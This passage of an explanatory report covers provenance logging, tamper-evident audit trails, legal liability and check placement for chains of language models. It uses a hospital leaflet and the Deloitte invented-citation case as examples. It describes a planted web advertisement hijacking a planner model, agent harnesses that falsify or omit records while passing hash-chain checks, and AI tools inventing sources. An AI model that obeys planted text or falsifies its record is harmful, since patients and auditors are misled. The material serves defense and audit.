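The June 2026 survey of 71 works found that systems for running agents record many steps and messages but rarely check them. Systems that check claims mostly compare the final answer with retrieved documents and ignore the texts in between. Security designs such as CaMeL track where values came from but often don't test whether the evidence supports a claim. The leaflet's record needs parts of all three approaches.

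None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue of benchmarks tests a complete chain of provenance, from the evidence through intermediate claims to the final answer and any repair, so nobody can look up how accurate a system's full record is. Completeness is especially hard to score because a missing entry leaves nothing to count. The survey suggests testing against a reference system that logs everything. It also found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed don't establish that their logs are tamper-evident (that later changes can be detected).

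The researchers may have missed some systems because they followed citations from 15 starting works, and no second person independently checked their ratings. Published descriptions can also leave out features that the software has. But Dai and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and the results support the same conclusion. In every framework, only the program that runs the agent writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting that program, and the other three keep only a log that the program writes itself.

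A chain of models from several companies would benefit from a common format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its record of each operation is called a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's name and version, the settings, and separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. These models can differ, for example when a particular version responds to a request for a general name such as "gpt-4".

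OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make the fields the hospital needs most "opt-in", so software that follows the standard can leave out the instructions, the input messages and the retrieved documents. Even when retrieved documents are logged, the basic entry for each is an identifier and a relevance score, not the text. With only the default fields, the log would show that the drafter ran and how long its output was, but not that 12 became 21. The hospital could use the format if it turned on the opt-in fields and added its own for claims and approvals.

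The format may still change. OpenTelemetry labels these conventions as in development. They moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August, according to a software vendor's blog post, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was at the final-draft stage by the end of August.

### Tamper-evident logs and a second writer

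If the leaflet harms someone, whoever runs the chain may have a reason to alter the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual protection, a hash chain. Let rᵢ be the i-th record and H the function that calculates fingerprints. Each record is stored with

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

which depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it. The first record uses a fixed starting value. If someone later changes the drafter's entry from 21 to 12, its fingerprint no longer matches, and a program that recalculates the chain reports the first mismatch.

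Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the altered chain will pass. The hospital can prevent this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor. A later rewrite would conflict with the auditor's copy.

The hash chain protects only what the program wrote in the first place. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's program falsify its own record in 28 runs. In 14 it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The program's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Records can also omit replies when nobody intends to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used program, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

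Their remedy is a second log that the first program can't write to. It saves everything that passes between the program and the model, along with the processes started and the files changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsified records. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making the records, and the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported no invented or altered entries in the 84 untouched records, and the omissions it reported there were ones SWE-agent had actually made. When models read records without the second log, the best one noticed about half of the alterations.

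These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the comparison works because both logs should contain the same text, as they should in the hospital's chain. There, a different team could run a gateway that every model call must pass through and that keeps its own copy of each call. For one set of runs, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls also matched the second log exactly. But in a chain with models from three companies, each provider holds only its own stage's calls, so the hospital would have to request copies from all three.

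A second log also helps settle claims about people. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim such as "a pharmacist approves every leaflet" until it specifies the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how to decide whether the claim is true. One unapproved leaflet can then contradict the claim, but supporting the claim requires an independent record of every leaflet published. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable.

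Suppose the rule requires a pharmacist to approve the exact text before publication, and the hospital's website independently logs that it published leaflet c26b. The only approval in the leaflet's record is for draft 5e41, and it concerns an omission. If the approval log is complete, this leaflet contradicts the hospital's claim. The mismatch wouldn't be visible if the approval recorded only the pharmacist's name and the time. Even an approval of the exact text wouldn't show whether the pharmacist had noticed the figure. Zhao's own example is a constructed case about emails, and the method hasn't been tested in practice.

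The log can also support a check while the chain is running. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code issues a signed receipt whenever a tool returns data. The receipt contains fingerprints of the input and output and a list of facts taken from the output. If a model then claims five results and the receipt lists three, a program detects the mismatch. With a receipt containing "reduction: 12 percent", the program would also catch the drafter's error. Code can reliably extract facts from structured data, but a trial report is mostly prose, so somebody would first have to confirm the figure.

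### Storage, privacy and rewritten claims

The records themselves take up little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping fingerprints and pointers in the log and the full texts elsewhere. At 512 bytes per record, a leaflet with 30 claims and three stages would produce 90 records, or about 46 kilobytes. The stored texts add to this, and careless copying adds more. The second log in *Hearsay* took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough. Judging whether a passage supports a claim, as VeriTrail does, takes far more computation than storing the answer.

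Privacy is a harder problem. The leaflet contains no patient data, but the same chain might write letters to individual patients, and its log would then hold their diagnoses at every stage. OpenTelemetry attaches a warning about sensitive information to the text of search queries. Deleting entries protects patients but breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, clears the encrypted contents of old records but keeps the rows, so the chain can still be verified. This works if the chain covers fingerprints of the contents rather than the contents. Once the texts are gone, though, nobody can use them to find out which stage removed "may". A fingerprint of a short text can also reveal the text, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of a few hundred common diagnoses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each text before fingerprinting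 it prevents this.

Claim identifiers are the weakest part of the leaflet's record. C1 covers a figure, a degree of certainty and an age group, each of which can change separately. Separate identifiers for the three would be better, but the stylizer might then merge two of the claims or combine one with a sentence about side effects. The new claim would need its own identifier and a list of the claims it came from. A program can compare words, but deciding whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim takes judgement, and people may disagree about the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes reliable tracing through paraphrases and summaries as an unsolved problem. A log that starts from the finished leaflet omits claims that a stage deleted, so the hospital should also record which of the plan's claims never reached the leaflet.

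Every fingerprint will match even if the trial report contains a misprint, so a complete log doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. Once someone discovers the misprint, a forward search from trial report 3f1c, like the printer query about later steps, will list every leaflet the hospital has to withdraw.

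## Which people and firms answer for a false output

The hospital can use a log to find which leaflets to withdraw, but people still have to withdraw them, warn the patients and pay for any harm. In 2025, a consulting firm and the Australian government had to work out who would handle similar duties over a report that cited invented sources. The government later released many of their letters and emails, so outsiders can see who did what.

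### An official report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that enforces the conditions on welfare payments. CFO Dive puts the contract at about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist. It also quoted a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

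Deloitte described the tools it had used in a letter of 2 September, which appears in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The employment department had approved a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing program code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two publishing tasks. These were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations using a full list of sources and a style guide. Deloitte concluded that the tools had caused the citation errors.

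Both tasks resembled the stylizer's job, since people had already decided the content and wanted to change only its form. But the letter doesn't include the drafts, the prompts or the source list, so an outsider can't tell whether some of the false citations were there before the tools ran.

Several people had a chance to notice the invented works. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections to the draft's footnotes and references on 1 July, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. The citations of the invented works had no links, so checking links couldn't expose them. After the errors became public, the department looked up the footnotes one by one and marked dozens for review. The reviewer wrote "This report does not exist" beside one article, but some of the other footnotes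 had only a wrong date or a misspelled name.

Only an outside check caught the errors. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. A journalist then questioned Deloitte and the department on 22 August. The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing.

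The released documents black out most names, so they show which groups could have checked the report but not how many people.

| Who | Chance to catch the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's project team | Could compare the tools' output with the sources | Deloitte promised action under its internal policies |
| The partner in charge | Could insist on that comparison before delivery | Reportedly leaving the firm |
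| The employment department's staff | Read the draft and tested its links | None mentioned in the released letters |
| Deloitte as a firm | Set the rules for review and for telling clients about AI | Apology, corrections and a partial refund |
| OpenAI, which made the models | None, as far as the letters show | None mentioned in the released letters |

The trade publication HCAMag reported the news about the partner in *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In its September letter, the firm had said that staff reviewed the output but missed some errors. Both statements may be true, but the first suggests that the firm needs to enforce its review rules, and the second that it needs a better method of review, one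 that would catch errors such as invented books.

### What Deloitte corrected and who paid

Deloitte first told the press that the content of each cited article was accurate and that a few titles didn't fully match their sources. That evening, it assured the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation. By 26 September, Deloitte had corrected the citations and revised the summary of the court case, and it maintained that its findings stood. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that another corrected version replaced that one in February 2026.

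Deloitte's corrections replaced six citations of a non-existent book with citations of a single real book chapter. According to HCAMag, Rudge objected that the new references didn't clearly show that the original claims rested on evidence. He has a point, because somebody still has to check that a real source supports the sentence that cites it.

A second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), records the department's demand for the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The department made the demand because the report had fallen below professional standards and Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors, but the employment department replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible.

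Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22 percent of the contract. The government paid the rest and bore the cost of its own staff's checking, though it kept a report whose recommendations Deloitte still defended. The released letters mention no payment to the academics the report credited with works they never wrote.

The department could rely on its contract, but a patient who reads a hospital leaflet has no contract with the firms that helped produce it. A companion document to the review, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), states that the firm accepts "no duty of care" to anyone but the Australian government. Whether such a disclaimer protects a firm from claims by the people its work affects depends on the law where they live.

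### The European duties and their dates

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, three suppliers provide the planner, drafter and stylizer models, and a fourth firm assembles them into the chain. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what firms must do before anyone is harmed, and authorities enforce it with orders and fines. It doesn't entitle an injured patient to compensation, so the patient would seek that under the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

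The AI Act's main requirements for suppliers and logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover the leaflet chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models must document them for firms that build on them | 2 August 2025 | Yes, for most commercial models |
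| Providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Probably |
| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 | Yes, as software |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only if the chain falls into this group |

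The National Law Review gives education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as other examples of listed uses. A chain that writes a general leaflet about a drug doesn't obviously fit any of these. One that chose treatment advice for individual patients might count as a medical device, which would change the answer.

If the chain were high-risk, the fourth firm would be its provider and the hospital its deployer. Article 25(4) would require the fourth firm and each model supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Authorities will be able to fine firms that don't make this agreement. Open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

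Under Article 25(2), a firm that turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An original provider could therefore put that sentence in its standard terms and leave the hospital's supplier to find the model's weaknesses without help.

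Articles 12, 19 and 26 set out the logging duties, and the July amendments did not change their wording. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The articles don't expressly require logs to include the text of every handoff, so a lawful log could still omit the change from 12 to 21.

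High-risk systems on the market before these duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### A patient who stops a medicine

Suppose a patient follows the planted advertisement in the leaflet, stops taking the other medicine and has a stroke. The Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so the patient can claim for the stroke and the resulting loss of income. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

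The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A patient who merely believed the drug cut readmissions by 21 percent instead of 12 has no claim, because false belief isn't a listed kind of damage. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so the hospital couldn't recover the cost of reprinting, and a government department with a faulty consulting report would have no claim either.

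The directive lists software as a product, and a product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety people are entitled to expect. But it's uncertain whether a false sentence makes the software defective. According to the directive's preamble, information isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that wrong health advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The patient would have to argue that the defective product is the chain, not the leaflet, because software for writing medical leaflets shouldn't pass on a stranger's advertisement. This seems the better reading, but the directive's articles don't settle it.

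If the court accepts the argument, the fourth firm is liable as manufacturer, including for defective components it built in. Each model supplier is also liable if its own model was defective and made the chain defective. The patient can demand the full amount from any of the liable firms, which then divide the cost under national law. If a supplier is outside the Union, its importer or authorised representative may also be liable.

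The planner's supplier has a good defence, because Article 11 exempts a component maker from liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. Models can't reliably resist planted text, so the supplier could argue that the fourth firm should not have let the planner read an open web page and choose the leaflet's advice from it. The drafter's supplier would find this defence harder to use for the figure of 21 percent, because the plan had given its model the right number. But a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to copy every number correctly.

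Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce liability for a defective product, so the fourth firm can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the outsider who planted the text or the pharmacist who missed it. A court may reduce the award if the patient was at fault, for example by ignoring the leaflet's instruction to ask a doctor first. Contract terms can't limit the firm's liability to the patient, so a sentence like Deloitte's would have no effect on this claim.

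Using the chain doesn't by itself make the hospital a manufacturer. The patient can still sue it under national negligence or contract law, which the directive leaves in place and which differs between countries. The hospital would become a manufacturer if it built the chain for its own use, or if it substantially modified the chain without the fourth firm's consent and put it back into service. Under the directive's general test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Replacing the drafter with an untested model could meet that test. Adding "warm" to the stylizer's instructions probably wouldn't, even though it might cause the stylizer to remove "may".

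### Evidence the patient can demand

A patient can't see at which stage the advertisement got in. Under Article 9, a patient who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the provenance record. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if the patient sues the fourth firm alone and the hospital holds the logs, the patient can't get the logs under this article.

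The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect, its causal link to the injury, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth firm could do so, for instance, with a record showing that the hospital added the advertisement by hand after the chain had finished.

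The articles don't specify what happens if the firm never kept a log. The firm can't disclose a record that doesn't exist, so the first presumption may not apply. The missing log would make the patient's case harder to prove, which could trigger the presumption about complexity, but the patient would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

Even a firm that kept logs may have deleted them before the patient sues. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the liable firm. The suit must also usually come within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires firms to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and even that rule probably doesn't apply to the leaflet chain.

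## Choosing what to check and where

Every check takes time and money and sometimes rejects a sound text, so the hospital can't run every test after every stage. Engineers faced the same choice long before language models, first on production lines and later in computer networks.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may misread the file, software may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A designer could reinforce each step, but it is simpler to send the file and then have the receiving computer read its copy back from disk and calculate a checksum, a short code like the fingerprints in the hospital's log. If this doesn't match the original's checksum, the program starts again.

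That comparison is still needed when the network is more reliable, because the network is only one of the places where damage can occur. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can be completed only with knowledge held by the application at the two ends of the system, so checks along the way may save effort but can't replace the final check.

Programmers at M.I.T. relied on such checks and assumed that files arrived intact, because their network used a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that join local networks. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no checksum applied. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

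Early checks can still make a system much faster. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 300 messages arrives complete about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and resending the whole file after each failure would take about 20 attempts. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat how much to check early as a question of performance, not correctness.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a chain of models. A checksum catches almost every error, so early checks don't affect whether the file ends up correct. But a chain has to change the text, and no checksum can distinguish a faithful leaflet from a false one. The final check needs judgement and misses some faults, so early checks can improve correctness too. Trying again is also less reliable, because a drafter that misread the plan once may misread it again. And some faults in a chain are caused by outsiders rather than by accident.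 Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, notes that Clark returned to the argument in 2000 because the internet had gained users who might not have others' interests at heart.

Saltzer and colleagues also warn that designers have to identify the ends correctly. In a phone call, slightly damaged sound is better than a delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. The recipient of a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more. A patient reading a leaflet at home is in the same position. The other end is the trial report, so a final check that compares the leaflet only with the draft leaves out most of the chain.

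### Inspection on a production line

Early research on production-line inspection focused on cost. Lindsay and Bishop (1964) studied where and how much to inspect to minimise the combined cost of inspection and scrap in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*. White (1966) showed in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* that, under certain conditions, it is best at each stage to inspect either the whole batch or none of it.

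A simple case shows why. Suppose a check costs c per text, a share p of texts has a fault, the check catches a share d of those faults, and each fault that gets through costs L. If the hospital checks a fraction f of its texts, the average cost per text is

f·c + (1 − f·d)·p·L.

The cost is a straight line in f, so it is lowest at one end. The hospital should check every text if d·p·L is greater than c, and otherwise check none.

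Early studies assumed that inspectors make no mistakes. Eppen and Hurst dropped that assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), but Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues found in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (2018) that a considerable number of studies had kept it. They call the assumption unrealistic. They also describe the basic trade-off between inspecting after every stage, which finds defects early but may cost more than it saves, and inspecting only at the end, which is cheaper but may mean repeating all the stages.

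In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) studied this trade-off at a Hewlett-Packard plant where inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost. The plant tested every board three times, first its individual components, then the working board and then the finished product. About 55 percent of the components the first test rejected were good. For three types of board, Chevalier and Wein calculated that dropping one or two tests would cut the expected cost of inspection, repair and undetected defects by 20, 23 and 6.5 percent. The best combination of tests differed for each type.

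The managers had been leaning towards more component testing and less testing of working boards. After the analysis, they dropped the component test for several boards. The engineers believed the changes saved money but couldn't isolate the model's effect on costs or on failures in customers' hands.

Chevalier and Wein couldn't calculate the best overall policy, because the number of defects that reach a test depends on the tests before it, and the plant had records of only one arrangement of tests. A chain of models has the same problem. The faults that early checks miss may be harder to find, so the hospital should measure its final check with the early checks running.

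Other assumptions fit a chain less well. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* assumes that defects arise independently at each stage, at known rates. In a chain, a wrong figure in the plan can lead to a wrong calculation in the draft, and a later model may repair a fault or reword it into a different one. Discarding a draft also wastes little unless a person has already spent time on it, whereas a factory that scraps a board loses material.

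Tang and Tang's 1994 review, which *When to Inspect!* summarises, includes some simpler rules. Manufacturers should inspect after steps that often produce defects, before expensive steps, and before steps that cover defects up. A stylizer can cover up defects because its rewrite makes a changed qualifier harder to notice. These rules are sensible, but Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, pointed out that people had adopted such rules for their intuitive appeal, without testing them empirically.

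### Tests for each handoff

Mirchandani, Agnetis and Rebello (1995) modelled inspection stations that detect only the defects of particular operations. Handoff tests can be specialised in the same way. The table shows a possible design for the leaflet. *Correction* means code inserts a known correct value, *return* means a stage runs again with a note of what failed, and *refusal* means the chain withholds the text and sends it to a person.

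| Text tested | Test | Run by | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Every claim cites an existing passage in an approved document | Code | Return to the planner; remove the claim if it fails again |
| Plan | The passage supports the whole claim | Model that sees the claim and the passage | Return to the planner |
| Draft, against the plan | Numbers, names and quotations survive | Code | Correction from the plan |
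| Draft, against the plan | Negations and qualifiers survive | Model with a checklist | Return to the drafter |
| Leaflet, against the draft | The same two tests | Code and model | Correction, or return to the stylizer |
| Leaflet, against the trial report | Every claim has support | Code for labelled figures, model for the rest | Return to the origin stage; refusal if it fails again |
| Leaflet, against the rules of conduct | The whole text is safe for its intended readers | Model that also sees the original request | Return if an added sentence would solve the problem; otherwise refusal |

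The first test stops the planted advertisement if the hospital hasn't approved the web page as a source of medical advice. The third test replaces the drafter's 21 with the plan's 12. The tests on the draft have to run again on the leaflet, because the stylizer drops "may" and "under 65" after the draft has passed.

Code matches text literally, so the hospital should forbid even reasonable conversions of numbers, such as changing "roughly 12 percent" to "about one in eight". For names, the code needs a list of accepted equivalents, such as a drug's brand name and its chemical name. Negations are harder to check because "not safe" can correctly become "unsafe". Code can flag the missing "not", but a model has to judge whether the meaning changed.

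A program can safely correct an error only when it has both the right value and the place to put it. In the financial chain, stages that received only a note about a wrong figure often deleted the figure without supplying the right one. A program that returns text to a stage for rewriting also needs to limit the number of attempts and rerun every test on the new version, because the rewrite may have introduced another error.

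Allowing a chain to refuse keeps it from publishing its last failed attempt when it runs out of tries. *VReAct* (2026) proposes that an agent return either an answer that named verifiers have accepted or an abstention that identifies where verification failed. Its basic layer is a few hundred lines of ordinary code and makes no model calls.

References need a different procedure, because a program can't tell from the text alone whether a book exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) looks for a reference in stored records, then on the web, then in scholarly databases, and stops as soon as one step confirms it, so the slow searches run only when the earlier steps fail. But any step can accept a reference and only the last can reject it, so a false match in the stored records would let an invented book through.

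### A budget for 1,000 texts

In an invented example, the planner introduces 100 faults in 1,000 texts, and the drafter and stylizer introduce 50 each. A check on the plan catches 75 percent of the planner's faults. A final check catches 50 percent of the planner's, 60 percent of the drafter's and 80 percent of the stylizer's, because older faults have had more chances to become disguised. Every fault that a check catches is repaired.

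The check on the plan alone leaves 25 + 50 + 50 = 125 faults. The final check alone leaves 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. With both checks, if their misses are independent, half of the planner's remaining 25 faults get past the final check, leaving 12.5 + 20 + 10 = 42.5.

| Checks | Faults left (100 planner, 50 drafter, 50 stylizer) | Faults left (160 planner, 20 drafter, 20 stylizer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
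| Plan only | 125 | 80 |
| Finished text only | 80 | 92 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32 |

If the planner introduces P of the 200 faults and the other two stages share the rest equally, the check on the plan alone leaves 200 − 0.75P faults and the final check alone leaves 60 + 0.2P. These are equal when P is about 147, so the check on the plan is better only if the planner introduces more than about 74 percent of the faults. Singh and Pawar's experiment is the extreme case, since they planted every error at the first stage.

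The figure of 42.5 is optimistic if the two checks tend to miss the same faults. In the worst case, all 25 planner faults that pass the first check also pass the final one, and 55 faults remain. Adding the plan check to the final check therefore removes between 25 and 37.5 more faults per 1,000 texts. The plan check is worth adding if its cost per text is below a threshold of between 2.5 and 3.75 percent of what a published fault costs the hospital.

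Catching faults early also saves repeated work. A planner fault found at the end requires rerunning all three stages, a drafter fault two, and a stylizer fault one. The final check alone would require 50 × 3 + 30 × 2 + 40 = 250 extra stage runs. Using both checks would require 75 + 12.5 × 3 + 30 × 2 + 40 = 212.5 if they miss faults independently, even though the chain repairs more faults. This assumes that each repair works the first time and that the hospital's records identify the stage where each fault began.

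### A planner that writes the tests

The same tests can be used for every leaflet, but a system that handles varied tasks needs new tests for each task. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, in which a planner divides a task into steps and writes tests for each step. Some tests are program code and others are instructions for a checking model. A step fails if any of its tests fails. If a step fails three times, VeriMAP makes a new plan, and it reports failure after five plans.

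GPT-4.1 did the planning, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini carried out and checked the steps. Both are old models now. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system got right.

| Tasks | One GPT-4.1 agent | Planned steps, no checks | VeriMAP, failed tests ignored | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 78.9 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
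| Harder programs | 36.5 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 32.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP did best on all five sets, but its lead over the single agent was only three of 74 harder programs and two of 500 olympiad problems. The fourth column shows a version in which a failed test didn't trigger another attempt. On four of the five sets, that version still achieved more than half of VeriMAP's gain over the unchecked system, probably because VeriMAP's steps exchange named values in a fixed format, while the unchecked system passed on raw text. Acting on failed tests added another 3 to 9 points.

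One olympiad problem shows what a well-chosen test can do. It asks for a value of x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. The model divided to isolate a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. A general-purpose checking model agreed. VeriMAP's test put both values back into the original equation. At x = 2 the left side is always 16, but at x = −2 it is always 0, so −2 is a solution for every a. The test worked because it went back to the original problem instead of following the previous step's reasoning.

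Results with other planners were mixed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6 percent of the news questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4 percent correctly. Of the five sets, the news questions are the most similar to the leaflet, and nearly all of their tests relied on a model's judgement instead of code.

A planner that writes its own tests can build its mistakes into them. If it misreads 12 percent as 21, its test will require the draft to contain 21. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example of a test that repeats a flawed assumption in the work it checks. The hospital, rather than the planner, should therefore write the tests that compare the plan with the trial report.

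### False alarms and delay

Passing VeriMAP's tests was weak evidence of a right answer on hard problems. In olympiad mathematics, wrong answers that passed made up 55.4 percent of all results, so well over half of the accepted answers were wrong. This is partly because VeriMAP retries until something passes, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly those the tests can't detect. On the harder programming tasks, the tests also rejected right answers in 21.6 percent of tasks, about half of all the tasks VeriMAP got right.

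Requiring a text to pass every test makes false alarms add up. If each test wrongly fails with probability a, and the tests err independently, a sound text with n tests fails at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With 30 claims and a false alarm rate of 1 percent per claim, 26 percent of accurate leaflets would fail the check. The hospital can limit the damage by returning only the claim that failed, so that a stage doesn't rewrite the other 29.

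Good early checks also make the final check's alarms less reliable. Suppose the final check in the budget wrongly flags 5 percent of sound texts, and no text has more than one fault. Used alone, it raises 120 real alarms and 40 false ones. When the check on the plan comes first, the final check raises about 83 real alarms and 44 false ones, so the false share rises from 25 to 35 percent. Staff who see a larger share of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, even though the early check has made the leaflets safer.

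The delay comes mostly from model calls and repeated work. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP averaged 1.85 plans per task on the harder programs, compared with 1.07 for a system with a general-purpose checking model. VeriMAP needed more plans partly because its tests caught more errors. Its code tests also made checking cheaper on programming tasks. For the leaflet, code checks can run first and stop an obviously faulty draft before a model reads it, and models can check separate claims at the same time. A hospital can wait a minute for a leaflet it will use for months, but a chain that answers patients' questions live may have to keep its slowest checks for risky topics.

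When resources are too limited to check everything thoroughly, matching checks to likely faults seems to work better than spreading them evenly. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested this on artificial web tasks for training agents. Directing checks to the most likely kinds of defect raised the share of workable tasks to 87.4 percent, from 70.4 percent with a single model verifier that used nearly the same number of tokens. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) also found that choosing checks by earlier results and the resources each check requires used a shared budget better than giving every answer the same checks.

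The hospital might use a model's confidence score to choose which claims to check more closely. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) warns that a single cut-off can direct checking to the wrong claims if the score is more reliable for some kinds of input than for others. For example, a score of 0.9 might be good evidence that a figure is right but poor evidence that a qualifier has been kept. Separate cut-offs helped only when scores weren't comparable across kinds of input, so the hospital should test whether this is true of its old leaflets before adding them.
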